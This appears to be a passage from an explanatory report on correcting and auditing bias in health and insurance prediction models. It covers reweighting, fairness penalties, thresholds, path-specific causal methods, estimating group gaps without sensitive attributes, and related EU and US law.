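Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, so that the outcome becomes equally common in each group. Each person's weight is:

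Weight = *p*(*a*) × *p*(*y*) / *p*(*a*, *y*)

Each person's weight is the share of people we would expect to have their attribute and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the wellness app example, 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women develop heart disease. Sick men get a weight of 0.75 and sick women 1.5, so each group counts as having 15 cases. The insurer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted data and can use that model without knowing anyone's sex.

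If men and women are equally likely to be sick but doctors miss half of the women's cases, reweighting corrects the difference in recorded rates. It can't identify the women whom doctors missed, so they are still labeled healthy. If the recorded rates are right, reweighting teaches the model false rates.

The label-changing method in the table above has the same aim. In the income data, it was 1.7 points less accurate than deletion, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this kind of correction loses.

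Ghili and colleagues object that equalising rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. In their invented admissions data, a college admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four from another, but rejects one protected applicant with the same record as an admitted applicant from the other group. The protected group has the higher admission rate only because its test scores are higher. Equalising the rates would mean rejecting more of its members, although the college already holds them to a stricter standard.

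### Fairness constraints and penalties

A developer can also build fairness into the training objective. A constraint minimises prediction error while keeping some gap between groups below a chosen limit. A penalty adds the gap to the error:

Minimise: prediction error + *λ* × unfairness

A larger *λ* makes the gap smaller but allows more error. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) worked out the best possible predictions under two such penalties, both of which push the groups towards the same distribution of scores.

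One penalty changes everyone's score a little. If the model is given each customer's sex, this penalty pairs men and women at the same percentile of their own group and brings their scores closer together. With groups of equal size and a *λ* of 0.25, a paired man and woman with scores of 28 and 24 would get 27 and 25. The other penalty gives some men and women exactly the same score, mainly those whose scores were already close, and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

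If a model isn't given a customer's sex when it makes a prediction, it has to infer it from other features. Generali Lince and colleagues describe an earlier proof that the most accurate model that gives each group the same distribution of scores bases its adjustments on how likely a person is to belong to each group, given those features. A man who walks 3,000 steps a day would therefore tend to get the adjustment meant for women. A fairness penalty can make a model rely more on proxies even as it closes the gap between groups. Guessing each person's sex and applying that group's correction generally fails to close the gap.

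The loss of accuracy depends on *λ* and on how much the groups differ. If the labels are biased, some of the measured loss isn't real, because when a model correctly predicts a condition that was never diagnosed, the prediction is counted as an error.

### Group-specific thresholds

The insurer can also leave the model unchanged and use a different cut-off for each group. It chooses the cut-offs that give the most accurate decisions while equalising some measure across the groups, such as the share of sick people offered a heart check. Hardt and colleagues proposed this kind of correction for equalized odds.

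Separate cut-offs can fully correct a penalty of known size. In the steps example, a model that includes sex scores every woman 10 points too low. If men qualify for a check at 20 points, a cut-off of 10 for women selects women who are as sick as the men selected. An attribute-blind model is harder to repair this way because its errors vary with step count, and a cut-off can't change how people rank within a group.

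When scores are already right, different cut-offs for men and women lead the insurer to refuse checks to some people while offering them to others at lower risk. With cut-offs of 25% for men and 15% for women, it would refuse a check to a man with a 24% risk and offer one to a woman with a 16% risk.

Thresholds also require each person's attribute when making a decision. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) points out that the method by Hardt and colleagues is unusable without it. Methods that alter one group's records before scoring them need the attribute too. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), such a method reduced a disparity from 14.0% to zero, while deleting one of two columns that together acted as a proxy raised it to 24.8%.

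### Deciding which routes are unfair

Sex can affect a health record through several routes. Women may walk less, which affects their health. They may also have different symptoms, see doctors more or less often, or meet doctors who take their symptoms less seriously. Path-specific methods try to remove the effects of some routes and keep those of others.

Averaging already makes such a choice. Lindholm and colleagues show that, under a simple causal diagram, the averaged price is the expected claim if someone set a customer's features to given values without changing the customer's sex. Averaging therefore removes the direct route from sex to claims but keeps every route that passes through the features. If women walk less because their neighbourhoods lack pavements, they still pay for walking less.

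*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives an early procedure for preventing an attribute from affecting predictions through a proxy. It restricts the model's weights so that the prediction stays the same when the proxy and everything it causes change. On a smartwatch, the proxy could be the sex entered in the user's profile, which adds 166 kcal to a man's resting calories. The model could still use calories, but only after subtracting 166 kcal for users whose profile says "male".

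Measuring the effect of doctors' bias is much harder, because nobody observes a patient's true health. Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, separate an attribute's biological effect on diagnosis, through the patient's health, from its direct effect, through the doctor's judgement. Their clues to true health are lab results and blood pressure, which the doctor could see, and survey answers about pain, mood and sleep, which the doctor could not.

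Liu and colleagues applied the method to 102 pairs of patient characteristics and diagnoses in UK Biobank. They present the estimates as a demonstration. The method relies on strong assumptions, including that health affects the clues and the diagnosis roughly linearly. A reliable version would help the insurer a great deal, because the direct route corresponds to *g*, the penalty in the steps example.

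### Path-specific fairness in health records

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, tested these ideas on four diseases. They predicted heart attacks, lupus and type 2 diabetes from the records of a New York medical centre with about 5.3 million patients, and schizophrenia from US Medicaid claims. They divided the effect of gender or race on each prediction into three parts:

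- The direct effect is the change in the prediction if the attribute changes and the rest of the record stays the same.
- The indirect effect passes through the clinical record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions.
- The spurious effect comes from background factors linked to the attribute, such as how often a person sees a doctor.

The researchers used earlier research on disparities to choose which effects to reduce for each disease. For heart attacks, they chose the direct and indirect effects of gender, because women often have different symptoms from men and receive late diagnoses. For schizophrenia, they prioritized the direct effect of race, because doctors overdiagnose the disease in Black patients.

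The table shows the results for heart attacks. The effects are in percentage points, and a positive figure means that being male makes the model more likely to flag a person.

| Method | AUROC | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.812 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Gender and race deleted | 0.814 | More than 5 | More than 14 |
| Causally fair resampling | 0.809 | None | About 11 |
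| Selecting features for accuracy and balance | 0.757 | None | 7.4 |
| Dropping the features that differ most by gender | 0.695 | None | 2.7 |

Causally fair resampling learns a "fair" distribution of the attribute and the clinical record, then averages predictions over it. It removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy, as did averaging over sex alone. Reducing the indirect effect lowered accuracy substantially, because the clinical record that carries this effect also contains most of the evidence about heart disease.

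No method was best for all four diseases. For diabetes, a training penalty on path-specific effects removed both the direct and indirect effects of race, with an AUROC of 0.689. Resampling reached an AUROC of 0.743 but left some of both effects. For schizophrenia, selecting features for accuracy and balance removed the direct effect and lowered the AUROC only from 0.759 to 0.758. Training for equalized odds did not maintain reasonable accuracy.

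The figures for deletion raise doubts about how well the researchers measured direct effects. A model that doesn't receive gender must give the same prediction when only gender changes, so gender's true direct effect is zero. Yet the estimate was more than 5 points for heart attacks and almost 9 for lupus, probably because the researchers reduced each clinical record to its most predictive features before estimating the effects. Any influence of gender through the omitted features could then appear direct.

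Kashyap and colleagues also conclude that uncorrected models exaggerate bias in the data. In the heart-attack records, the direct and indirect effects of gender were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. But the researchers turned the model's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off that balances missed cases against false alarms. For an uncommon disease, such a cut-off flags far more people than are diagnosed, so gaps between groups can be much larger in the predictions than in the records.

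### Changing the label or improving the sensor

If the bias comes from what the insurer recorded, better data can reduce it more than any of these corrections. The clearest example is the cost-based care algorithm in "Bias measured in health models and trackers". Adding race to that algorithm would probably have changed little, but using a label that included health removed most of the bias.

A new label can have its own bias. For example, a count of diagnosed conditions still misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The insurer also needs to know the attribute for a sample of customers to check whether the new label has helped.

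The argument for sensors rests more on reasoning than on direct tests. If the watch counted steps correctly while someone pushed a pram, men and women in that example would both average 8,000 steps, and an attribute-blind model would score them equally. A correction based on sex fixes only the average. It adjusts the score of every woman, including those who never push a pram, and does not adjust the scores of men who do.

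The closest evidence comes from New York bail cases, which courts assign to judges almost at random. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) shows that an algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between people who would have the same true outcome. The watch that misses women's steps fits this description. The researchers used the bail cases to measure these differences and remove them from the inputs. The resulting algorithms no longer discriminated and also made more accurate predictions. A better sensor might do more than this statistical adjustment to existing records, but it might also cost too much to be worthwhile.

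### Comparing the methods

| Method | When it needs the attribute | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Never | Direct use of the attribute | Bias carried by proxies, and errors that the attribute would have corrected |
| Erasure | In fitting, and for some methods in use | Some or all of the information in the features | Often nonlinear traces, and a loss of medical information |
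| Averaging, or train then mask | In training | The penalty's effect on the weights of other features | Gaps due to the features themselves, and errors that the attribute would have corrected |
| Attribute kept as an input | In training and use | Features that mean different things in different groups | Label bias, which the model reproduces in full |
| Reweighting | In training | Differences in recorded outcome rates | Wrong labels for individuals, and false rates if the records were right |
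| Fairness constraint or penalty | In training, and optionally in use | The chosen gap, as far as the limit or *λ* requires | Other gaps, and wrong adjustments for people who resemble another group |
| Group-specific thresholds | In setting the cut-offs and in use | The chosen gap in decisions | Errors in the ranking within each group |
| Path-specific methods | In training, along with a causal diagram | Effects through the routes judged unfair | Effects through the other routes, and any mistakes in the diagram |
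| Better label | Only to check the result | A biased definition of the outcome | Sensor errors, and any bias in the new label |
| Better sensor | Only to check the result | Measurement errors for each person | Biased labels |

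## Auditing when the attribute was never collected, and what the law allows

Nearly every test and correction described so far requires people's sex, age or ethnicity, at least for a sample. Many companies have never collected this information, and Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*. Laws forbid collecting it in some fields, privacy standards encourage companies to hold as little personal data as possible, and companies fear bad publicity. An insurer that never recorded ethnicity, to avoid discriminating, may be unable to test for ethnic bias.

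Sex and age are easier to audit because watch owners usually enter both in their profiles. The insurer can keep them in a separate file that the model never receives. Ethnicity is more likely to be missing. The examples below still compare men and women, to match the earlier ones, but the arithmetic is the same for two ethnic groups.

Suppose the insurer has 100 male and 100 female customers, and its model gives a discount to 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the insurer doesn't know which customers are women.

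### Asking a sample of customers

The insurer could ask some of its customers for the missing attribute. Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported labels because assigning people to a group without asking them can itself be harmful.

If the insurer had many more customers and got answers from 400 men and 400 women, the survey would measure the 20-point gap to within about 7 points either way. Gaps for small groups are harder to measure. If an ethnic group makes up 5% of customers, 800 random respondents would include only about 40 of its members, and the margin would grow to about 16 points. The insurer can't single out members of the group to invite, because it doesn't know who they are. It could send more surveys to areas where many of them live, then weight the answers to correct for oversampling those areas.

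People who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the response rate is 60% among women who were refused a discount, perhaps because they are annoyed, but only 30% among everyone else. The survey would then show that 60% of men and 25% of women got the discount, a gap of 35 points. The insurer could notice a problem, because only 38% of respondents got the discount, compared with 50% of all customers. But reweighting the answers to match that 50% would still leave a gap of about 36 points, because women would still be overrepresented among the refused customers who answered.

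### Leaving the data with a third party

A trusted third party can hold the attribute so that the insurer never sees it. Fabris and colleagues mention earlier proposals in which people disclose their attributes to such a party or share them in encrypted form. In a simple version, the insurer sends the third party a list of customer numbers and decisions, and gets back only the discount rate for each group.

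Group rates can still reveal which group a customer belongs to. If the insurer requests the rates for all customers, then requests them again without one customer, only the rate for that customer's group changes. The third party therefore has to limit repeated requests and withhold figures for very small groups.

### Guessing each person's group

Companies that lack the attribute often infer it. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta has measured racial fairness by predicting race from zip codes and US census data, and that Twitter has used a similar approach.

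Suppose the insurer has a classifier that correctly guesses the sex of 70% of men and 70% of women, about the same accuracy as the best model that used a week of step counts. The table shows what the insurer would find if the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to who got the discount.

| Guessed group | Who is in it | Who got the discount | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Men" | 70 men, 30 women | 42 men, 12 women | 54% |
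| "Women" | 70 women, 30 men | 28 women, 18 men | 46% |

The insurer measures a gap of 8 points, although the true gap is 20. Each guessed group includes some people of the other sex, which brings the two rates closer.

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on this error for two groups. It applies if, among people of the same real sex, the guess is independent of the decision:

Error in the gap ≤ true gap × (share of guessed men who are women + share of guessed women who are men)

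In this example, the limit is 20 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 12 points, which equals the error. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise trusting a measured gap only when the classifier is accurate and the true gap is small. This advice is awkward for auditors because companies tend to investigate when they already suspect a large gap.

The researchers also found large errors when they measured bias on real data. They guessed the race of defendants in the COMPAS records from their surnames, then measured how differently several models treated each race. The measured gap could be as small as 0.02 when the true gap was more than 0.10. Random forests were less fair than decision trees, but looked fairer under the guessed races.

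### When guesses exaggerate the gap

Guessing the attribute can also make a gap look much larger than it is. In the earlier steps example, men average 8,000 steps a day and women 7,000, and the discount goes to anyone who averages at least 8,000. Half of the men and 37% of the women qualify, so the true gap is 13 points. A classifier that uses only steps labels anyone above 7,500 a man. None of the people it labels women qualify, but 87% of those it labels men do, so the measured gap is 87 points. The limit above doesn't apply because steps determine both the guess and the discount.

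Using probabilities instead of guesses solves this problem. Each customer counts partly as a man and partly as a woman, in proportion to the probability of each. A customer with a 54% chance of being a woman adds 0.54 to the number of women and, if that customer has a discount, 0.54 to the number of women with a discount. In the steps example, this method gives the correct rates of 50% and 37%.

Weighting works there because the probabilities account for everything that determines the discount. In the first example they don't, and weighting makes the error worse. Each person guessed to be a man has a 70% chance of being a man, and each person guessed to be a woman has a 30% chance of being a man. The weighted discount rates are 51.6% for men and 48.4% for women, so the measured gap shrinks to 3.2 points.

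An auditor inside the company is therefore better placed than an outsider who has only surnames or zip codes, because, as Fabris and colleagues point out, a company can usually estimate the attribute from all of its model's inputs. But the estimated probabilities must be accurate for the company's own customers. An insurer that estimated them from All of Us data and applied them to people like those in UK Biobank, where women take more steps than men, would conclude that the discount favoured men when it favoured women.

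### Estimating group totals

An auditor needs to know how many women got the discount, but not which customers are women. Fabris and colleagues therefore use quantification, a family of methods that estimate a group's share of a set of people without trying to label each person correctly.

A simple version corrects the classifier's count for its known error rates. If a share *p* of some customers are women, the classifier labels 70% of those women and 30% of the men as women. The share it labels as women is therefore:

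0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

Among the 100 customers with a discount, the classifier labels 46 as women. Solving 0.46 = 0.3 + 0.4*p* gives *p* = 0.40, or 40 women. Among the 100 customers without a discount, it labels 54 as women, which gives 60 women. So 40 of the 100 women and 60 of the 100 men have a discount. The insurer has found the true 20-point gap, even though the classifier mislabels 30% of customers.

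The insurer has to estimate the error rates from a sample of people whose sex is known. If it runs its model on that sample, it can estimate the rates separately for people who would and would not get the discount, so it no longer has to assume that the guesses are independent of the decisions.

These methods measured selection-rate gaps more accurately than earlier ones in tests under five conditions that complicate real audits, such as changes in the population after the labelled sample was collected. Fabris and colleagues also found two methods that estimated gaps precisely but classified individuals poorly, so it is harder for a company to misuse the audit to infer its customers' ethnicity.

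However, the correction divides by 0.4 here, which makes random errors 2.5 times as large. The estimate of 40% women could be off by 24 points in either direction with 100 discounted customers, but by only about 2.4 points with 10,000. With a weaker proxy, the insurer would need far more customers for the same precision. If it had to distinguish Black from White customers by daily steps alone, with an AUROC of 0.54, the correction would make random errors about 18 times as large.

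### Three weak classifiers

Zhu and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need a labelled sample from the insurer's own customers. It estimates the error rates of three weak classifiers from how often they agree.

Suppose half the customers are women, each classifier is equally accurate for both sexes, and their mistakes are independent. Two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of people. If an insurer sees every pair agree 58% of the time and knows that the classifiers are better than guessing, it can infer that each is 70% accurate. It can then divide the measured gap of 8 points by 0.4 to estimate a true gap of 20 points. Zhu and colleagues argue that weak classifiers are preferable because they reveal less about individuals. One they used on the COMPAS data was about 69% accurate.

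The assumption that the classifiers make independent mistakes is doubtful for watch data. A short man may take short steps, burn few calories at rest and walk slowly, so three classifiers based on these features could all mistake him for a woman. If shared mistakes raised agreement to 75%, the insurer would conclude that each classifier was 85% accurate. It would then estimate a gap of about 11 points, just over half the true gap.

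### Why fixing the guessed groups does not fix the real ones

A company might try to use the same guesses to correct its decisions. Generali Lince and colleagues tested this in 2026 on predictions of a numerical score. They guessed each person's group, then applied the correction designed for that group. In simulated data, the predictions for the actual groups stayed about as far apart as before.

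The discount example shows how this can happen. The insurer sees rates of 54% for guessed men and 46% for guessed women, and moves both to 50% by lowering each guessed man's chance of a discount by 4 percentage points and raising each guessed woman's by 4. The measured gap is now zero. But 30% of men get the increase meant for women, and 30% of women get the reduction meant for men. The true rates become 58.4% for men and 41.6% for women, so 16.8 points of the original 20-point gap remain.

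The simple correction for error rates can't detect the remaining gap, because dividing a measured gap of zero by 0.4 still gives zero. The insurer's decisions now depend on the guesses, so the assumption behind that calculation no longer holds. To find the gap, the insurer would need real labels for a sample and the corrected model's decisions on that sample.

Generali Lince and colleagues' method, FAUST, did bring predictions for the real groups closer together. It adjusts each prediction using the probability that the person belongs to each group, instead of assigning the person to a single group. It still needs a labelled dataset to estimate those probabilities.

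### European data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process certain kinds of personal data, including health data and data that reveals ethnic origin, only under strict exceptions. Sex and age are not among these kinds, so an audit by sex or age does not need an exception for the attribute itself. But a heart-risk score is health data, so an audit that uses one needs an exception whichever groups it compares.

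These rules also apply to inferred ethnicity. Papageorgiou (2024) argues in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive data even when the guess is wrong. The data used to make the guess can also be sensitive, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that data counts as sensitive if it can indirectly reveal sensitive information. Some legal scholars would limit this to data that supports a reliable inference, but the court has set no accuracy threshold.

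Deleting ethnicity therefore does not by itself satisfy the GDPR. The table still contains health data, and it could also count as data revealing ethnicity if the insurer can infer ethnicity from the other columns. The risk is clearest when the insurer does this on purpose, as in an audit.

The EU may soon change these rules. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that in October 2026 EU governments agreed on a common position on a package of changes to data law. In mid-November, the site still described the GDPR changes as plans.

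### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended this permission in July 2026 through a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. A small company that runs a wellness app could therefore use ethnicity data to check its model for bias.

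The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
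- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits difficult, because an insurer that relies on Article 4a can't give its customers' ethnicity data to an auditor. The third-party arrangement described above might still work, because customers would give their ethnicity directly to the third party and the insurer would never hold it. But Article 4a gives permission only to providers and users of AI systems, so the third party would probably need another legal basis, such as customers' explicit consent.

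The requirement to delete the data also makes monitoring harder, because an insurer that retrains its model every year may have to collect ethnicity again for each new audit.

The duty to look for bias comes from Article 10 of the AI Act, not Article 4a. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. The Act classifies systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

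Deleting the attribute will not satisfy Article 10, because the duty concerns biases in the data and deletion leaves proxies and biased labels in place. It is less clear what would be enough. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules require providers to show sufficient effort but do not define a method at all.

### US rules on health-care decision tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule could cover a model that a hospital uses to decide who is offered a heart check, but probably not one that sets the price of life insurance.

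The rule, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has three parts. The first forbids organisations from discriminating through these tools. The second requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs "measure" a protected attribute. The third requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified. In a letter, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for identifying the tools.

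Deleting the attribute seems to take a tool outside the rule's second and third parts, unless another input also counts as measuring it. The watch uses sex to calculate resting calories, but whether they therefore "measure" sex is open to argument. The first part applies whatever the inputs are. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which it considers a large part of the problem with AI in health care.

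The rule therefore gives hospitals an incentive to delete attributes even where this makes predictions worse. If a hospital uses a tool that includes race to correct for unreliable family histories, as in the bowel cancer study, it has to identify the tool and reduce its risks. It may avoid these duties, at least as far as race is concerned, by using the less accurate race-blind version.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

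Hospitals also get information about the AI tools in their medical-records software under a separate set of US rules. According to the law firm Fenwick, HHS proposed in December 2025 to remove a requirement for model cards, which describe how such tools work. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule, issued in October 2026, kept most of the proposal's main aims but was much less sweeping. A hospital that relies on model cards to find out whether a tool uses race or sex would need to check whether the final rule still requires them.

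### The US retreat from disparate impact

The US legal term for indirect discrimination is disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against it. The order did not repeal any law passed by Congress.

In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, so agencies were their main enforcers.

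Deleting ethnicity goes further towards satisfying Title VI than it used to, because HHS now has to show that discrimination was intentional. But HHS still considers statistical gaps, along with other evidence, when it investigates intent. An organisation that deleted ethnicity and then deliberately substituted zip codes could still be liable.

The change may also discourage some of the corrections described in "Using the attribute in training to correct predictions". HHS says its old rules encouraged organisations to make decisions based on race to reduce their legal risk. A hospital that gives Black and White patients different cut-offs to close a gap may now face a greater risk of a complaint than one that leaves the gap alone. Title VI does not cover sex or age, so the change does not affect the laws against discrimination on those grounds.

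### State insurance rules

States regulate most insurance in the US, and some have addressed proxies directly. A 2021 Colorado law restricts how insurers use outside consumer data, including lifestyle data, and models built on it. Smartwatch data would probably count as lifestyle data. An insurer breaks the law if outside data is correlated with a characteristic such as race or sex and its use leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for a group, beyond what the insurer can justify by the group's expected losses and costs. The law does not list age among these characteristics.

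In 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance for insurers on similar data and AI systems. The department expects an insurer to check whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer has to find out whether there is a legitimate explanation, then look for a less discriminatory alternative.

Deleting the attribute would not satisfy either state's rules, because both cover a model's effects on different groups as well as its inputs. An insurer should check for later amendments before relying on either.
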